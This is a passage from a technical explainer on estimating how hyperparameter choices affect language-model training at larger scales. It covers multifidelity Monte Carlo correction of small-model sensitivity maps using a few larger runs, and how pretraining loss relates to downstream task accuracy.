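However, testing all the changes together cannot show how many transferred. The result could come from 20 small gains, or from a few large ones that outweighed several losses. Removing each change in turn would take another 20 runs of about two hours each, which is practical at this size but not at the frontier. The test also only doubled the depth, and the batch-size example shows that a setting can stop being the best choice after a similar increase in scale.

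### Correcting a small map with a few larger runs

A developer who can do some runs at an intermediate size can combine them with many small ones. Engineers call this a multifidelity method, and use it when an accurate simulation takes much more computation than a rough one. *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation of Variance and Sensitivity Indices* (Qian, Peherstorfer and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to Sobol indices, the shares of variance due to each input.

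Let v be the quantity of interest, such as the average loss or the variance due to the learning rate. The developer trains m configurations at both sizes and M configurations, including those m, at the small size only. The combined estimate is

v = v_large(m) + a · [v_small(M) − v_small(m)]

Suppose the variance due to the learning rate is 0.032 in the large runs. In the small model, it is 0.050 for the same configurations and 0.060 for the full set. The shared configurations evidently understate the variance, so with a = 0.8 the estimate for the large model rises to 0.032 + 0.8 × 0.010 = 0.040. The difference between the two small-model variances is zero on average, so using the small model doesn't bias the estimate for the large one, even if the two behave differently.

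The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the two models' losses for the same configurations. For an average, the best choice of a is ρ times the ratio of the large model's standard deviation to the small model's. With the best division of compute, the variance of the estimate, compared with spending everything on large runs, is

(√(1 − ρ²) + √(wρ²))²

where w is the compute of one small run as a fraction of one large run. The table assumes that a large run takes 1,000 times as much compute.

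| Correlation ρ | Variance compared with large runs only | Small runs per large run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 18 |
| 0.8 | 39% | 42 |
| 0.9 | 22% | 65 |
| 0.95 | 12% | 96 |
| 0.99 | 3% | 222 |

Even if small runs took no compute, the variance could not fall below 1 − ρ² times its original value, so a correlation of 0.5 saves at most a quarter of the compute.

This correlation can weaken greatly if the optimum shifts with scale. Suppose the small model's loss is x² and the large model's is (x − 1)², with x uniform on [−3, 3]. The two curves have the same shape, but their correlation is only 0.61, and the method would save about a third of the compute. Shifting the small model's settings by 1 before pairing the runs would raise the correlation to 1. A developer should therefore apply muP or a fitted law before pairing runs, and can use the resulting correlation to judge how well that rule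 works.

Estimating Sobol indices also takes more large runs than one might expect from the formula. The usual method is to train pairs of configurations that share one setting and differ in all the others. The covariance of their losses equals the variance due to the shared setting. Estimating every first-order and total index for seven settings takes nine runs per random sample, so 20 samples take 180 large runs. That is feasible at an intermediate size but not at the frontier.

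In Qian and colleagues' tests, the method reached a given accuracy up to ten times faster than the high-fidelity model alone. It also ranked the inputs clearly where the standard method could not. The tests used a mathematical function and a simulation of a reacting fluid, not neural networks. With neural networks, differences between random seeds would lower the correlation.

Adding model sizes doesn't always help. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) explains that the value of each low-fidelity model depends on the others in the estimate. An 8-million-parameter model may add little if a 34-million-parameter one already captures the same differences between configurations. However many sizes a developer combines, the corrected map describes the largest size in the estimate, so any prediction beyond that size is still an extrapolation.

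### From loss to capabilities

A map of loss is useful only if lower loss makes a model better at the tasks people care about. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have similar capabilities, even if their size, settings or architecture differ. They checked this on multiple-choice tests of science, reading and general knowledge, and found that models with the same loss had similar accuracy on each test. The relationship between loss and accuracy varied widely from test to test.

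For a fixed dataset, the accuracy on a task is then roughly a function h of the loss, and a small change in setting x changes accuracy by

h′(L) · ∂L/∂x

where h′(L) is the slope of the accuracy curve at loss L. The slope is the same for every setting, so the settings that matter most for loss also matter most for accuracy, unless the curve is flat.

But the size of the effect can change greatly with scale. Suppose accuracy on a four-choice test depends on the loss L as 25% + 50%/(1 + e^(10(L − 2.5))). Raising the loss by 0.02 lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points in a small model with a loss of 3.0, but by 2.5 points in a larger model with a loss of 2.5. A developer who judged the mistake by the small model's accuracy would conclude that it was harmless.

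The curve for a particular task can also be hard to predict. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale, while others improved suddenly, got worse, or got worse before improving. Their approach avoids predicting these curves. If two designs train on the same data and one reaches every loss with less compute, it should also reach the corresponding capabilities with less compute, whatever they are.

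This argument fails when the data change, because each dataset has its own curve. Adding code to the training data could make a model much better at programming while leaving its loss on ordinary web text unchanged or slightly higher. A map that includes the data mixture therefore needs direct measurements of capabilities. Comparing models after fine-tuning also requires direct measurements, because architectures with similar losses, such as the Funnel Transformer and the ordinary transformer, can perform very differently once fine-tuned.
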